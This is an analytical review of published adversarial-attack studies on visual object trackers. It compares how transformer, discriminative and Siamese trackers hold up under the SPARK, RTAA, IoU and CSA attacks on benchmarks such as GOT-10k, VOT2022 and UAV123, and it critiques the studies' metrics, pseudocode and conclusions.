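Under SPARK, TransT-SEG tracks about 5 per cent of a sequence before it fails, compared with 77 per cent on clean video. The attacks reduce EAO and VOT robustness about equally for masks and boxes, but they reduce VOT accuracy more for masks. SPARK lowers accuracy by 64.5 per cent for masks and 48.3 per cent for boxes, and RTAA lowers it by 28.8 and 8.7 per cent. The group concludes from this that attacks hurt mask accuracy more than box accuracy. However, VOT accuracy counts only the frames before a failure, and few such frames remain under these two attacks, so the conclusion is based on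 a small and unusual part of the data.

SPARK is the stronger attack on VOT, but RTAA was stronger on GOT-10k and also did more damage to TransT on UAV123, except at the smallest budget tested. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues conclude that the ranking of attacks depends on the dataset, the protocol and the settings. The scoring rules may explain the difference more specifically. VOT's restarts favour an attack that breaks tracking early, whereas on GOT-10k and UAV123 a tracker that finds its target again still earns overlap. SPARK may break tracking sooner than RTAA but be worse at keeping the tracker lost. The study did not test this, and it also used different models, TransT-SEG on VOT and TransT on the other two benchmarks.

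The VOT2022 test confirms that white-box attacks can disable TransT's design. But it included no Siamese trackers, so it can't show whether correlation would have withstood the attacks any better.

### Sixteen times the budget

In a second experiment, the group varied the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ for both attacks on TransT, using videos from UAV123. The five values were 2.55, 5.1, 10.2, 20.4 and 40.8, or 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 per cent of the pixel range. Each attack took ten steps per frame, with a step size $\alpha$ of 1 for RTAA and 0.3 for SPARK.

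A larger budget hardly increased the damage SPARK did. According to the caption of the plots, its five curves lie on top of one another. A sentence in the body of the paper states the opposite, that the budget affected SPARK but barely affected RTAA. The caption is more likely to be right, because the paper's discussion and the poster by Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues both describe SPARK as the stable one. RTAA gave the same result at the three largest budgets and a different one at the two smallest. This variation also fits the finding that SPARK outperforms RTAA only at a budget of 2.55, where RTAA is weakest.

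The group attributes SPARK's stability to its memory of up to 30 earlier frames, which reduces the effect of changing what a single frame may contribute.

The step sizes probably matter as well. Starting from zero, SPARK's ten steps of 0.3 can move the perturbation by at most 3 units. The smallest budget would cut that to 2.55, and the other four would have no effect. In later frames the attack starts from the previous perturbation, so the budget can start to limit it, but within a single frame the step size restricts the attack more than the budget does. RTAA's ten steps of 1 add up to 10 units, just under the third budget of 10.2. Raising the budget to 20.4 or 40.8 doesn't let the perturbation move any further within a frame, and this is where RTAA's results stop changing.

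The original RTAA sets the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so a larger budget also means larger steps. The sweep changed the budget but kept the step size fixed, so it tests only the effect of the budget itself, which is narrower than how TransT responds to stronger noise.

### What the printed algorithm limits

The meaning of $\epsilon$ in this study is itself uncertain. As printed, each RTAA step consists of two updates (leaving out the one that keeps pixel values between 0 and 255):

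$$I^{adv}\leftarrow I^{adv}+\text{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\mathcal{P}+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla\mathcal{L})\big),\qquad \mathcal{P}\leftarrow I^{adv}-I.$$

$I$ is the clean search region, $I^{adv}$ is the attacked one, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the perturbation so far. The clip applies only to the amount added in each step, so nothing limits the total perturbation. If the first term on the right were $I$ instead of $I^{adv}$, every step would start from the clean image and the total could not exceed $\epsilon$.

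Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the limit is 10, the step size is 1 and the gradient always points upwards. The first step adds 1, so $\mathcal{P}$ is 1. The second adds 1 + 1 = 2, and the next two add 4 and 8, for a total of 15. The fifth would add 16, but the clip reduces this to 10, and each remaining step also adds 10. After ten steps the pixel is at 175, which is 75 above its clean value despite the nominal limit of 10.

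The next frame starts from a clean search region but inherits $\mathcal{P}$ = 75. Suppose the clean value is again 100. The clip now cuts the first addition to 10 whether the gradient points up or down, and over the whole frame the gradient can only move the total between 99 and 100. An attack that worked like this would mostly repeat an old pattern regardless of the new frame, which is a reason to suspect an error in the pseudocode rather than in the program.

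SPARK's pseudocode clips the current frame's perturbation, then adds the sum of the previous 30 without clipping it. Thirty perturbations in the same direction, each at the limit of 2.55, add up to 76.5 units. This pseudocode, too, can't be quite right as printed, because its last lines build the finished image from earlier frames only, which would omit the perturbation just computed.

The group wrote the pseudocode to describe two separate programs in common terms, and such a summary can omit a symbol even if the program is correct. The only way to be sure what the experiments limited is to check the released code, but the images offer some independent evidence, at least for SPARK. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues counted the search regions in one VOT2022 video, "bubble", whose structural similarity to the clean version fell below 50 per cent. They call these regions super-perturbed.

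| Budget $\epsilon$ | Super-perturbed frames | Their mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 7 | 36.86% |
| 5.1 | 7 | 40.96% |
| 10.2 | 13 | 41.08% |
| 20.4 | 13 | 41.97% |
| 40.8 | 14 | 42.53% |

In the first row, SPARK's total noise almost certainly exceeded the stated limit of 2.55. The similarity index multiplies a term for brightness by a term for contrast and structure. With the index's standard constants for 8-bit images, noise between −2.55 and 2.55 can't lower the contrast and structure term below about 0.89, even in a perfectly flat patch, and it hardly changes the brightness term unless the patch is almost black. A mean of 37 per cent therefore requires much larger changes, and the group describes the noise in such frames as noticeable.

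The images are less conclusive for RTAA. A correctly enforced limit of 10 could have produced its mean similarity of 60 per cent on TransT-SEG, although that figure looks suspicious beside SPARK's 94 per cent. Noise of up to 10 units in each direction can bring the similarity index below 0.4 in a flat patch.

SPARK's noise is also very uneven over time. Some frames of the same video kept a similarity of 99.95 per cent at every budget, while others were badly distorted. Noise that builds up between the attack's resets would produce such a pattern. (The mean similarity of the super-perturbed frames rises with the budget, which the group reads as more visible noise at low budgets. But the rows average over different sets of frames, and milder cases that only just cross the 50 per cent line would raise the mean by themselves.)

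On UAV123, SPARK does similar damage to TransT under all five nominal limits, but none of them seems to have limited the attack's total noise. The flat curves therefore don't show that changing pixel values by 1 per cent is enough to defeat TransT.

Large noise can also damage tracking even when it isn't computed from gradients, and the usual control for this is random noise of the same size. Jia and colleagues ran this control for the original RTAA. On UAV123, random perturbations lowered DaSiamRPN's success score only from 0.592 to 0.572, while the attack lowered it to 0.026, so nearly all of the damage came from how the attack chose the noise rather than from its size. The 2024 study has no such control for TransT. If its perturbations did far exceed 10 units, ordinary image corruption may have caused some of the loss.

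### Is TransT more fragile than the Siamese trackers?

The evidence that TransT is more vulnerable than SiamRPN comes from SPARK. When all three trackers faced the same attack, TransT lost the most by every measure and finished last. Anyone who expects an attacker to use this version of SPARK has a reason to prefer SiamRPN, even though it performs poorly on clean video.

A claim about general fragility should rest on the attack that hurt each tracker most, because a white-box test is supposed to approach the worst case. For all three trackers that attack is RTAA, and the scores are 0.048, 0.037 and 0.032. SiamRPN's 0.279 under SPARK shows that SPARK failed to find perturbations that would break the tracker, since RTAA evidently found them with the same gradients. This assumes that the two attacks used comparable amounts of noise, which the budget problem leaves open.

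SPARK's weak result on SiamRPN is odd, because the attack was developed on trackers of this type and should have worked best on them. In SPARK's original tests on OTB100, SiamRPN with an AlexNet backbone lost more than nine-tenths of its precision, whereas in the 2024 study SiamRPN lost less than a third of its AO, though the benchmarks and metrics differ. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe no tuning of the attacks for individual trackers. A step size or number of steps that works well on TransT may work poorly on SiamRPN, so part of the gap between them may come from the settings.

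The comparison also uses weak Siamese trackers. SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN are three years older than TransT, and their clean AO of about 0.4 is well below the 0.517 of SiamRPN++, which the study did not attack. For DaSiamRPN, the researchers used a checkpoint (saved trained weights) released for testing on OTB100. It scores 0.389 on clean GOT-10k video, slightly below SiamRPN, which DaSiamRPN was meant to improve on, so it may not show the design at its best.

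Even a comparison with a strong, well-matched Siamese tracker would not show what causes a difference in robustness. TransT differs from SiamRPN in its backbone, training data and prediction head as well as its fusion step, and the backbone alone made a large difference in SPARK's original tests. A cleaner test would attack the version of TransT in which Chen and colleagues replaced cross-attention with correlation and kept the rest of the tracker the same. The 2024 study did not include that version. Jia and colleagues' 2024 tests of RTAA did at least narrow the difference in age and accuracy by comparing TransT with SiamRPN++ and SiamCAR, a newer Siamese tracker.

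## Seven trackers under the same black-box attacks

The white-box tests on GOT-10k covered only one transformer tracker, which is too few to tell whether accurate trackers tend to be fragile. Black-box attacks can be run on more trackers. In 2024, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran the IoU attack on seven trackers and CSA on five of them. The table lists average overlap (AO) on the GOT-10k test videos, from the most to the least accurate tracker, with relative drops in brackets.

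| Tracker | Type | Clean AO | AO under IoU attack | Drop | AO under CSA | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack | one-stream transformer | 0.729 | 0.597 | 13.2 points (18.1%) | 0.716 | 1.3 points (1.8%) |
| TransT | two-stream transformer | 0.723 | 0.532 | 19.1 points (26.4%) | 0.679 | 4.4 points (6.1%) |
| MixFormer | one-stream transformer | 0.696 | 0.625 | 7.1 points (10.2%) | 0.638 | 5.8 points (8.3%) |
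| PrDiMP | discriminative | 0.645 | 0.585 | 6.0 points (9.3%) | not run | |
| DiMP | discriminative | 0.602 | 0.549 | 5.3 points (8.8%) | not run | |
| SiamRPN | Siamese | 0.406 | 0.364 | 4.2 points (10.3%) | 0.382 | 2.4 points (5.9%) |
| DaSiamRPN | Siamese | 0.389 | 0.320 | 6.9 points (17.7%) | 0.314 | 7.5 points (19.3%) |

### Rankings under the IoU attack

Depending on the measure, the most robust tracker is MixFormer, SiamRPN or DiMP.

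| Rank | Highest score after attack | Smallest absolute drop | Smallest relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MixFormer | SiamRPN | DiMP |
| 2 | ROMTrack | DiMP | PrDiMP |
| 3 | PrDiMP | PrDiMP | MixFormer |
| 4 | DiMP | DaSiamRPN | SiamRPN |
| 5 | TransT | MixFormer | DaSiamRPN |
| 6 | SiamRPN | ROMTrack | ROMTrack |
| 7 | DaSiamRPN | TransT | TransT |

TransT does badly in all three columns. On clean video it leads PrDiMP by 7.8 points and DiMP by 12.1, but under attack it falls 5.3 points behind PrDiMP and 1.7 behind DiMP, both older designs. If an attacker uses this attack on a fraction $f$ of the videos, the expected AO is 0.723 − 0.191$f$ for TransT and 0.645 − 0.060$f$ for PrDiMP. The two are equal at $f$ ≈ 0.60, so someone who expects attacks on a smaller share of their videos would still do better with TransT than with PrDiMP.

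MixFormer is an obvious counterexample to the idea that more accurate trackers are more vulnerable to attack. It has the third-highest clean score and the highest score under attack, and it loses just over a third as many points as TransT. Its relative drop is almost the same as SiamRPN's, although their clean scores differ by 29 points.

SiamRPN has the smallest absolute drop mainly because its score is lower to begin with. Under attack, it still scores 16.8 points below TransT, the most damaged of the transformer trackers.

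### Do accurate trackers lose more?

A rank correlation gives a rough answer. Number the trackers from 1 to 7 by clean AO, highest first, and again by drop, largest first. If $d_i$ is the difference between tracker $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of trackers, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

$\rho$ is 1 if more accurate trackers always lose more, −1 if they always lose less, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For the relative drop, the differences in rank, ignoring sign, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4. Their squares add up to 34, so $\rho$ = 1 − 204/336 ≈ 0.39. For the absolute drop, the differences are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 14, so $\rho$ = 0.75.

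With seven trackers, neither correlation is strong evidence that accuracy and fragility are related. If they were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.39 in either direction would occur about 40 per cent of the time, and one of at least 0.75 about 7 per cent of the time.

The correlation also depends partly on whether drops are measured in absolute or relative terms. If the attack took 14 per cent of every tracker's score, the absolute drops would rise with the clean scores and $\rho$ would be 1, although every tracker would be equally fragile in proportion. With a loss of seven points for every tracker, the relative drops would be smaller for trackers with higher clean scores, and $\rho$ would be −1. A positive correlation in relative terms is therefore better evidence that higher-scoring trackers are more fragile, because dividing by a higher clean score makes the relative drop smaller.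 Here, however, the relative correlation is the weaker of the two.

It is also unstable:

- Leaving out one tracker at a time moves the relative figure anywhere from 0.09 (without TransT or ROMTrack) to 0.60 (without either Siamese tracker).
- Four trackers have relative drops between 8.8 and 10.3 per cent, close enough for a second run to reorder them. Depending on their order, $\rho$ would lie between 0.25 and 0.61.
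- TransT ranks above MixFormer on clean video probably only because it learned from more datasets. Swapping their clean ranks, with the drops unchanged, lowers $\rho$ to 0.25.

In their ABBG paper, also from 2024, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran the IoU attack on an eighth tracker, TransT-M, a later version of TransT that also predicts masks. Its AO fell from 0.734 to 0.587, or by 20.0 per cent. Including it instead raises the correlations to 0.55 and 0.79, and the absolute one would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. But TransT-M is closely related to TransT, so including it mostly counts one fragile design twice. The original seven have the same problem, because PrDiMP builds on DiMP and DaSiamRPN builds on SiamRPN.

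The overlap threshold affects the correlation between clean score and relative drop even more than the choice of trackers does. GOT-10k's two success rates rank the trackers in the same order as AO when there is no attack, but the correlation is only 0.14 for SR0.5, compared with 0.82 for the stricter SR0.75.

| Tracker | SR0.5, clean → attacked | Relative drop | SR0.75, clean → attacked | Relative drop |
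|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack | 0.830 → 0.678 | 18.3% | 0.702 → 0.536 | 23.7% |
| TransT | 0.823 → 0.611 | 25.8% | 0.682 → 0.432 | 36.7% |
| MixFormer | 0.791 → 0.713 | 9.9% | 0.656 → 0.543 | 17.2% |
| PrDiMP | 0.751 → 0.696 | 7.3% | 0.540 → 0.421 | 22.0% |
| DiMP | 0.717 → 0.653 | 8.9% | 0.463 → 0.372 | 19.7% |
| SiamRPN | 0.499 → 0.442 | 11.4% | 0.101 → 0.107 | −5.9% |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.465 → 0.376 | 19.1% | 0.090 → 0.081 | 10.0% |

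The strict threshold gives the best support for the idea that accuracy and fragility go together, though it comes with a caveat. The two Siamese trackers rarely draw a box that tight even on clean video, and SiamRPN does so slightly more often under attack. Noise that nudges its boxes about probably lifts some frames over the bar while pushing others below it. A tracker whose boxes mostly clear the bar can only lose from such nudges. So the high correlation may just mean that precise boxes are easy to spoil, which is a narrower claim than that accurate trackers lose their targets more easily. (Anyone who tries three metrics and two kinds of drop will also find a high correlation sooner or later.)

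Across the seven trackers, higher accuracy doesn't consistently go with a larger or smaller relative drop in score. MixFormer is far more accurate than DaSiamRPN and loses a smaller share of its score, while TransT is far more accurate than SiamRPN and loses a larger share. The discriminative trackers have mid-range accuracy and lose the smallest share. This comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of design, because the three most accurate trackers are also the three transformers.

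A better test would compare trackers of different designs with similar clean scores, and the original IoU attack paper of 2021 contains one. Jia and colleagues attacked SiamRPN++ and DiMP, whose clean success scores on OTB100 were 0.695 and 0.671. SiamRPN++ lost 28 per cent of its score and DiMP lost 12 per cent. SiamRPN++ also lost more on NFS30, VOT2016, VOT2018 and VOT2019, although it was less accurate than DiMP on the last two before the attack. The two lost about the same share, roughly 27 per cent, only on long videos. Differences this large between similarly accurate trackers must come from something other than accuracy. But neither tracker is a transformer, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of attention.

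### CSA reverses the order

Under CSA, the correlation between clean AO and drop is −0.70, whether the drop is relative or absolute. ROMTrack, the most accurate tracker, loses the least, and DaSiamRPN, the least accurate, loses the most. With five trackers, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 23 per cent of the time, so the evidence that accuracy protects a tracker is no stronger than the evidence for the opposite under the IoU attack.

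The ranking of the three transformers changes too. MixFormer loses the smallest share under the IoU attack and the largest under CSA. The share ROMTrack loses is ten times as large under the IoU attack as under CSA. A tracker's robustness to one of these attacks is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness to the other.

The two Siamese trackers differ more from each other than from some of the transformers. CSA lowers SiamRPN's score by 5.9 per cent, about as much as TransT's, but lowers DaSiamRPN's by 19.3 per cent. Averaging the two Siamese trackers would hide this threefold difference. Both compare template and search region by correlation and use variants of the same shallow backbone, AlexNet, and their clean scores are less than two points apart. They differ in training data and in how they handle distractors, and the DaSiamRPN weights used in this study were released for another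 benchmark.

CSA's generators were trained to fool SiamRPN++, yet its close relative SiamRPN loses no more than TransT does. This may be because SiamRPN++ and TransT both use versions of ResNet-50, so noise made for one may work better on the other than on SiamRPN, which uses AlexNet. The 2024 study didn't test this. Yan and colleagues trained the generators on GOT-10k's training videos, which may also make the noise more effective on GOT-10k than on other datasets. In their own transfer test on LaSOT, DaSiamRPN, which uses correlation, and DiMP, which uses a learned classifier, lost almost equal shares of their scores (12.7 and 12.0 per cent).

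As with any transfer attack, a small drop under CSA may only mean that the noise does not fit the victim tracker. This problem is likely to grow with newer designs. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari et al., 2026) describes earlier tracking attacks, including CSA and the IoU attack, as closely tied to their victim architectures and poorly compatible with recent trackers based on the segmentation model SAM.

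### Two summaries of one experiment

The group's slides and paper conflict on more than the white-box results. On the last slide, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues credit transformer trackers in general with "superior robustness". In the paper's conclusion, they emphasize these trackers' larger drops, then add that the existing attacks did not challenge the trackers significantly.

Much of the tension comes from the word "robustness", which can mean a high score under attack or a small drop in score. ROMTrack is robust only in the first sense. Both senses appear in the slides, one of which states that the transformers' scores fell more under the IoU attack.

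Some of the paper's statements don't match the table under either meaning. The paper ranks ROMTrack, TransT and MixFormer as the three most robust trackers after both black-box attacks, judged by AO and SR0.5. This matches their order by AO under CSA, but under the IoU attack MixFormer comes first and TransT fifth. The paper also places the discriminative trackers immediately after the transformers, although both beat TransT. It also reports that all three transformers lose more than almost all other trackers under the IoU attack. This is true of TransT and ROMTrack, but MixFormer's relative drop is smaller than that of both Siamese trackers.

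The score under attack is the right measure for choosing a tracker where attacks are likely, because a tracker that starts with a low score and loses little is still bad. The relative drop is better for judging whether a design made tracking more fragile, because it accounts for each tracker's starting score more fairly than the absolute drop does. But the relative drop can still make a strong tracker look more robust than it is. For example, MixFormer loses slightly more points than DaSiamRPN but a much smaller share of its score.

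The IoU attack reduces ROMTrack's average overlap by 18 per cent, which takes it from the top of the clean ranking to a score below DiMP's on clean video. The paper still calls the attack's effect on ROMTrack and MixFormer "trivial", and ROMTrack's loss is much smaller than the losses white-box attacks cause for TransT.

### Boxes and masks on VOT2022

The group repeated both attacks on TransT-SEG and MixFormerM under the VOT2022 short-term protocol. OSTrack is missing from the GOT-10k comparison. The evidence for it comes from *TrackPGD* (Nokabadi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024), which tested OSTrackSTS, the version of OSTrack that produces masks. The TransT-M figures come from the ABBG paper.

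| Tracker | Output | Attack | EAO | VOT accuracy | VOT robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT-SEG | box | none | 0.299 | 0.472 | 0.772 |
| | | CSA | 0.285 | 0.477 | 0.744 |
| | | IoU | 0.231 | 0.495 | 0.569 |
| MixFormerM | box | none | 0.303 | 0.479 | 0.780 |
| | | CSA | 0.308 | 0.478 | 0.791 |
| | | IoU | 0.246 | 0.458 | 0.665 |
| TransT-SEG | mask | none | 0.500 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| | | CSA | 0.458 | 0.736 | 0.779 |
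| | | IoU | 0.334 | 0.710 | 0.588 |
| TransT-M | mask | none | 0.542 | 0.744 | 0.866 |
| | | CSA | 0.480 | 0.719 | 0.815 |
| | | IoU | 0.332 | 0.654 | 0.646 |
| MixFormerM | mask | none | 0.589 | 0.798 | 0.880 |
| | | CSA | 0.562 | 0.803 | 0.857 |
| | | IoU | 0.359 | 0.660 | 0.677 |
| OSTrackSTS | mask | none | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| | | CSA | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| | | IoU | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

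Among the mask results, the more accurate trackers lose more under the IoU attack. The relative drop in EAO is 33 per cent for TransT-SEG, 39 per cent for TransT-M and MixFormerM, and 47 per cent for OSTrackSTS. EAO ranges from 0.50 to 0.59 before the attack and from 0.31 to 0.36 under it, so most of the later trackers' improvement over TransT-SEG disappears. But the comparison covers only four trackers, all of them transformers and two of them closely related, and their masks do not all come from the same kind of network. TransT-SEG predicts box and mask together, whereas MixFormerM and OSTrackSTS pass the tracker's result to a separate segmentation network, AlphaRefine, so their mask scores depend on both networks. This may be why MixFormerM loses 39 per cent of its EAO for masks under the IoU attack and only 19 per cent for boxes.

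The box results look strange even without an attack. TransT-SEG has a box accuracy of 0.472, but Nokabadi and colleagues report an AO of 0.719 for it on clean GOT-10k video. VOT accuracy leaves out the frames after a failure, so if anything it should be higher than AO. The evaluation may have compared predicted masks with filled-in boxes, which could explain the low accuracy. An object often covers only about half of its box, so even a perfect mask would get an overlap of about 0.5. The papers don't discuss this. If it did happen, the box rows are a poor measure of how good the boxes were, although a drop in VOT robustness would still indicate that the tracker lost the target more often.

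Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues conclude from the VOT2022 mask results that MixFormerM is more robust than TransT-SEG in EAO, accuracy and VOT robustness. Under the IoU attack, only the VOT robustness results fully support this, with MixFormerM scoring higher than TransT-SEG and losing a smaller percentage of its original score. MixFormerM's EAO is also higher after the attack but falls by a larger percentage. Its accuracy is lower after the attack, and its percentage drop is more than three times TransT-SEG's.

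OSTrackSTS was also tested in VOT's unsupervised experiment, which runs trackers without restarts. Its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.62 under CSA and to 0.48 under the IoU attack. MixFormerM's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65 under CSA, but one of its figures for the IoU attack must be wrong. The table lists an AUC of 0.51 and a drop of 15.40 per cent, but a fall from 0.72 to 0.51 is 29 per cent. An AUC of 0.61 would match the printed percentage. If 0.51 is correct, the two trackers lose about the same share of their AUC under the IoU attack, and if the percentage is correct, OSTrackSTS loses nearly twice as large a share.

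CSA slightly improved MixFormerM's bounding-box EAO and robustness on VOT. An attack is unlikely to systematically help a tracker, so differences of about one point in these tables, including ROMTrack's 1.3-point drop under CSA on GOT-10k, are best treated as noise.

### The noise limit

The group also tested how much the IoU attack's noise limit, normally 10,000, matters by attacking ROMTrack on UAV123 with three different values.

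| Noise limit | AUC | Precision | Normalised precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.74 | 90.83 | 85.30 |
| 8,000 | 66.85 | 89.31 | 83.00 |
| 10,000 | 65.46 | 87.81 | 81.73 |
| 12,000 | 63.61 | 86.31 | 79.71 |

Raising the limit from 8,000 to 12,000 more than doubles the loss of AUC, from 2.9 to 6.1 points. The second increase does more damage than the first, so the loss is still growing at the highest limit. The group concludes that ROMTrack is robust to the IoU attack on UAV123, since no metric fell by more than 9 per cent. But they also weakened the attack to save time, allowing at most ten of the steps that add noise, whereas the original has no cap. At the standard limit, ROMTrack lost 6.1 per cent of its AUC here and 18.1 per cent of its AO on GOT-10k. The cap could explain part of that gap, as could the different videos and metrics.

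The paper describes the limit as applying to the L1 norm, the sum of all the changes in pixel values. That can hardly be right, because a colour frame of 1280 × 720 pixels has about 2.76 million values, so a total change of 10,000 would average 0.004 units per value on a scale from 0 to 255. The limit more likely applies to the Euclidean norm, which Jia and colleagues used to measure their perturbations. A limit of 10,000 would then allow a typical change of about 6 units per value. It would be stricter for large frames, since a frame with half the width and height could receive twice as much noise per pixel.

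All seven trackers ran on the same GOT-10k videos, so frame size can't favour one of them. The attack stops early once the overlap is low enough, so the trackers may still have received different amounts of noise. A tracker whose overlap drops quickly gets less noise than one attacked until the limit, which would make the gap between fragile and robust trackers look smaller than it is. The GOT-10k table lists neither the noise nor the number of queries for each tracker.

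It also lacks the random-noise control that the 2021 paper included. On OTB100, random noise of the same strength lowered SiamRPN++'s score by about a third as much as the IoU attack did, and DiMP's by about 15 per cent as much. Some of TransT's 19.1-point loss may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to noisy images.

### The random start

Jia and colleagues reported in 2021 that the type of random noise used at the start hardly affects how much damage the attack does. The 2024 study found the attack highly sensitive to its starting point, which would explain why some runs on ROMTrack stalled until the group restarted them. Both findings can be true, because a particular random draw can leave the search stuck even if the type of noise (uniform or Gaussian, say) doesn't matter.

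Replacing stalled runs with more successful restarts could make a tracker look more fragile than it is, because a run is more likely to stall when the tracker's box does not move. It is unclear whether runs were restarted on GOT-10k as well as UAV123.

TransT's relative drop on GOT-10k is 8 percentage points larger than ROMTrack's and 16 larger than MixFormer's. The random start probably does not explain gaps this large over 180 videos.

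## Other studies that attacked both families

The scores for the seven trackers all come from one research group. The closest outside check is *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers* (2024), in which Peng Ye, Chen and colleagues ran CSA, the IoU attack and RTAA on TransT and MixFormer. (Peng Ye is not the Ye of the OSTrack paper.) They attacked no Siamese tracker, so their results can only confirm or correct the transformer half of the comparison. The last column of the table gives the reproducibility study's scores for the same pairings of attack and tracker.

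| Tracker | Attack | OTB100 AUC | VOT2018 EAO | GOT-10k AO | GOT-10k AO, reproducibility study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT | none | 0.690 | 0.302 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| | CSA | 0.661 | 0.304 | 0.702 | 0.679 |
| | IoU | 0.625 | 0.160 | 0.529 | 0.532 |
| | RTAA | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| MixFormer | none | 0.696 | 0.180 | 0.716 | 0.696 |
| | CSA | 0.640 | 0.162 | 0.680 | 0.638 |
| | IoU | 0.555 | 0.110 | 0.554 | 0.625 |
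| | RTAA | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.048 | not run |

### What a second group could and could not repeat

For TransT on GOT-10k, the two groups' scores under RTAA and the IoU attack differ by at most 0.3 points, even though the IoU attack starts from random noise. TransT's heavy loss under the IoU attack was therefore probably not an accident of one run. CSA did less damage in the second study, but it hurt MixFormer more than TransT on all three benchmarks, as it had in the first. The type of backbone that TransT shares with SiamRPN++ can't explain this result, since it should have made TransT more vulnerable than MixFormer.

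Under the IoU attack, MixFormer lost 10.2 per cent of its AO in the reproducibility study but 22.6 per cent here, almost as much as TransT. The smaller loss had been the best counterexample to the idea that accurate trackers are fragile. With the new figure, the rank correlation between clean AO and relative drop across the seven trackers rises from 0.39 to 0.57, while the correlation between clean AO and absolute drop falls from 0.75 to 0.68. Both remain weak evidence, and the calculation now mixes two studies. The higher clean score suggests that Ye and colleagues used different trained weights for MixFormer, but different attack settings could also explain the gap.

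On OTB100 the two transformers change order, with the IoU attack reducing TransT's AUC by 9.4 per cent and MixFormer's by 20.3 per cent. The original IoU attack paper reported losses of 28 per cent for SiamRPN++ and 12 per cent for DiMP on the same benchmark, and all four trackers have clean scores between 0.671 and 0.696. TransT is therefore the least damaged of these four on OTB100, whereas on GOT-10k it was the most damaged of seven. Differences between the groups' settings could explain part of this, but TransT's loss varies from 9.4 to 26.5 per cent within the second study alone. Ranking trackers by their resistance to this attack would require more than one benchmark.

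### The 90 per cent claim and RTAA on MixFormer

The abstract of the journal article, published in July 2024, claims white-box "attack success rates" above 90 per cent. The article never defines an attack success rate; the only success rate it defines is the usual overlap score for trackers. The numbers that fit the claim are relative drops under RTAA: 93.2 and 97.4 per cent of AUC on OTB100, 96.1 and 95.4 per cent of EAO on VOT2018, and 93.3 and 93.6 per cent of AO on GOT-10k, with MixFormer first in each pair. An attack success rate is normally the share of frames or videos in which an attack achieves its goal, and that share can't be calculated from a drop in the average score. The preprint that Ye and colleagues posted in May 2024 reports the same experiments, but its abstract doesn't make the claim.

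The article also doesn't explain how RTAA ran on MixFormer, a combination the reproducibility study marks as "not applicable". It describes RTAA's classification and regression losses in general terms, without stating which the attack used on a tracker that outputs a single box. The regression loss alone could have worked, since it needs only a predicted box to compare with a correct and a false one, and it did more damage than the classification loss in the original RTAA tests. Noise generated on another tracker is a less likely explanation, because transferred noise rarely causes a drop close to 93 per cent.

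If the result is sound, MixFormer is no harder to break than TransT once the attacker has a suitable loss. Under attack, MixFormer scores 0.048 on GOT-10k and TransT scores 0.046. That would confirm that "not applicable" described a limit of the published attack and did not mean MixFormer had any real protection. But the article also omits RTAA's noise limit and number of steps, so nobody could repeat the experiment from it.

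The article defines precision as the reciprocal of the average distance between predicted and true centres, but its scores almost certainly use the standard 20-pixel threshold. Under the stated definition, MixFormer's clean precision of 0.908 would mean an average error of 1.1 pixels, which is hardly possible. MixFormer's clean EAO on VOT2018 is oddly low. It fails 149 times on unattacked video, against 72 times for TransT, yet does about as well as TransT or better on the other two benchmarks. MixFormer's relative drops on VOT2018 are therefore measured from a doubtful baseline.

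### RTAA on five trackers

The second 2024 check comes from the group that invented RTAA, and it does include Siamese trackers. Jia and colleagues attacked SiamRPN++, DiMP, RT-MDNet, TransT and SiamCAR, an anchor-free Siamese tracker. They used each tracker's own training loss and changed each pixel by at most 10 units. The table gives clean and attacked scores, with the absolute drop in points and the relative drop in brackets.

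| Tracker | OTB100 AUC | UAV123 AUC | LaSOT AUC | VOT2018 EAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 → 0.038 (65.7; 94.5%) | 0.606 → 0.043 (56.3; 92.9%) | 0.494 → 0.038 (45.6; 92.3%) | 0.415 → 0.082 (33.3; 80.2%) |
| SiamCAR | 0.697 → 0.126 (57.1; 81.9%) | 0.621 → 0.052 (56.9; 91.6%) | 0.516 → 0.163 (35.3; 68.4%) | 0.354 → 0.104 (25.0; 70.6%) |
| RT-MDNet | 0.643 → 0.131 (51.2; 79.6%) | 0.512 → 0.079 (43.3; 84.6%) | 0.325 → 0.113 (21.2; 65.2%) | 0.176 → 0.076 (10.0; 56.8%) |
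| DiMP | 0.686 → 0.064 (62.2; 90.7%) | 0.646 → 0.051 (59.5; 92.1%) | 0.560 → 0.131 (42.9; 76.6%) | 0.412 → 0.089 (32.3; 78.4%) |
| TransT | 0.689 → 0.164 (52.5; 76.2%) | 0.679 → 0.170 (50.9; 75.0%) | 0.654 → 0.148 (50.6; 77.4%) | 0.287 → 0.090 (19.7; 68.6%) |

TransT keeps a higher score under attack here than SiamRPN++ and has a smaller relative drop on all six benchmarks, including VOT2016 and VOT2019. SiamCAR is closer to TransT, but TransT still has the smaller relative drop on every benchmark except LaSOT and VOT2019. The two Siamese trackers differ by 24 percentage points on LaSOT, so neither can represent correlation-based trackers in general.

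Clean accuracy can't explain the OTB100 results. Four of the five trackers have clean scores within 1.1 points of one another, but their relative drops range from 76 to 95 per cent. Across all five, clean score and relative drop show no consistent relationship, with rank correlations of 0.3 on OTB100, 0.4 on LaSOT and −0.3 on UAV123.

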